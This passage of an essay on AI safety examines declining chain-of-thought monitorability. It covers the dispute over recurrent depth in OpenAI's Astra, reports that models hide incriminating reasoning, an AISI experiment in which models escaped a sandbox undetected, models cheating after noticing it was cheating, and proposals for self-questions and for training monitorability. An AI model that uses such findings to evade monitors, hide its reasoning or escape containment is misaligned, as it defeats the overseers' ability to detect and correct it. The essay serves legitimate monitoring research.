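Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, following an earlier report by The Information. It said the method can reduce the computing power needed for each prompt, so developers have a commercial reason to use it whatever its effect on oversight.

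Gizmodo reported that safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused OpenAI of apparently crossing one of the industry's few red lines, according to *What Is a Looped Transformer?*, a company's guide to the technique. Critics could also point to OpenAI's earlier position. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results.

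Pachocki replied that the reporting was confused, and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This matters because GPT-4, an older model, was poor at reasoning without a written chain of thought. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post about the dispute, said the reply eased the worst fears. It argued that OpenAI had probably used far fewer loops than was practical, but still saw the design as a step towards models that do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden chains of thought.

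If Pachocki's figure is right, depth alone probably doesn't account for Astra's improvement. Training can teach a model to use each layer better, so doubling the depth could come with a much larger gain in ability. That answers the charge that OpenAI has built a model with enormous hidden depth. But it also suggests that models will get better at unwritten reasoning even if nobody changes the architecture, which is a concern for monitoring.

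Outsiders can't easily check how much sequential computation a company's models can do between readable tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that companies work with independent evaluators to publish verified reports of this figure. The reports would cover internal models, including prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. Evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the designs, and employees could alert them to false statements.

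### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI adds that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a model whose reasoning contains less incriminating evidence might also receive fewer flags for the same conduct.

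Tomek Korbak, the 2025 paper's first author and an OpenAI employee at the time, shared the concern. He wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack.

In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The study measured monitorability indirectly, through models' ability to perform tasks without a chain of thought (no-CoT ability) and their ability to control their chain of thought when told to. Some changes in architecture improved no-CoT ability, so Pachocki's reply about Astra's depth doesn't mean that architecture never matters. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more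 capable.

No-CoT ability also improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is when it predicts text, before it has any training in reasoning:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the correct next token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Developers spend a lot of money on lowering perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on better base models are consistently better at working without written reasoning. draganover asks all leading companies to publish both their models' perplexity and how well the models perform without written reasoning.

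A correlation across model generations can't show that better prediction alone is responsible, because newer models also differ in their data, design and later training. But a causal link is plausible, because a model can more easily predict the next token of a proof or program if it can work out part of the argument within a single forward pass. Training on prediction should therefore directly reward unwritten reasoning.

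In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki gives a similar explanation and adds another. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the content of a chain of thought, and hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users partly to help it keep to this policy. But modern agents mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Habits that training encourages in the messages may spread to the reasoning.

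Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to repair some of the damage, and hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that can access its internal activity. The same essay says that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki and the critics therefore agree about the decline more than the argument over recurrent depth would suggest. They disagree more about whether OpenAI's design choices made the problem worse.

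The trend extends beyond one company. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for UK AISI in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

If reasoning becomes less informative, overseers will have to rely more on actions. 凤凰网科技 describes an experiment in which the Institute had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor read only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all trials, so it escaped undetected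 in about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Simple misconduct is harder to detect, in actions as in reasoning, because it gives a monitor less to notice.

### What a self-question could reveal

None of these studies isolates the effect of self-questioning on monitorability, and it isn't clear that any study has. Guan and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning and added questions from an overseer, but we can't infer from either change what would happen if a model asked itself more questions in a trace of the same length.

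The cheating study comes closest to suggesting that some self-questions would help a monitor. UK AISI found cases in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would count as cheating, and then went ahead. A question such as "Would this be cheating?" did not stop the model in those cases, but it would be very useful to a monitor because it draws attention to the action and shows that the model had recognised the problem. It would also help an overseer judge a later claim that the model had misunderstood the rules.

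Decomposing questions could reveal a plan. If a model working on a hacking task writes "Where might someone have posted the solution?", the question reveals the shortcut before the model takes it. If the model sends the question to a search engine, as in some versions of self-ask, even a monitor that reads only actions will see it. When separate copies of a model answer the sub-questions, they can communicate only through text, so a monitor has a fuller record. A checking question such as "Is 14 right?" is about whether a result is correct, so it would rarely expose misconduct.

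A prompt could tell a model to ask whether each action is allowed, but the model might answer "yes" every time as a formality. It would also answer "yes" in good faith if it mistakenly believed the rules permitted a shortcut. In both cases, the monitor would still have to examine the action itself, despite the reassuring answer.

Developers could instead train for informative reasoning directly. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's verdicts, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. The method improved monitorability in all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

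Under such a reward, a self-question would be worth writing only if it or its answer helped predict the model's actions. But a convincing excuse can also predict an action very well. Like the coding agent's remark about the outdated test, it would help a monitor without faithfully explaining why the model acted.

An experiment on self-questions would need tasks on which models sometimes cheat, and would compare questions with statements of the same content and length. The researchers would have to count how often the model cheats as well as how often a monitor catches it. Suppose a model cheats 100 times when it writes statements, and the monitor catches 80. If the model cheated only 40 times when it wrote self-questions, and the monitor caught 25, the detection rate would fall from 80% to 62.5%, but the number of undetected cases would also fall, from 20 to 15.
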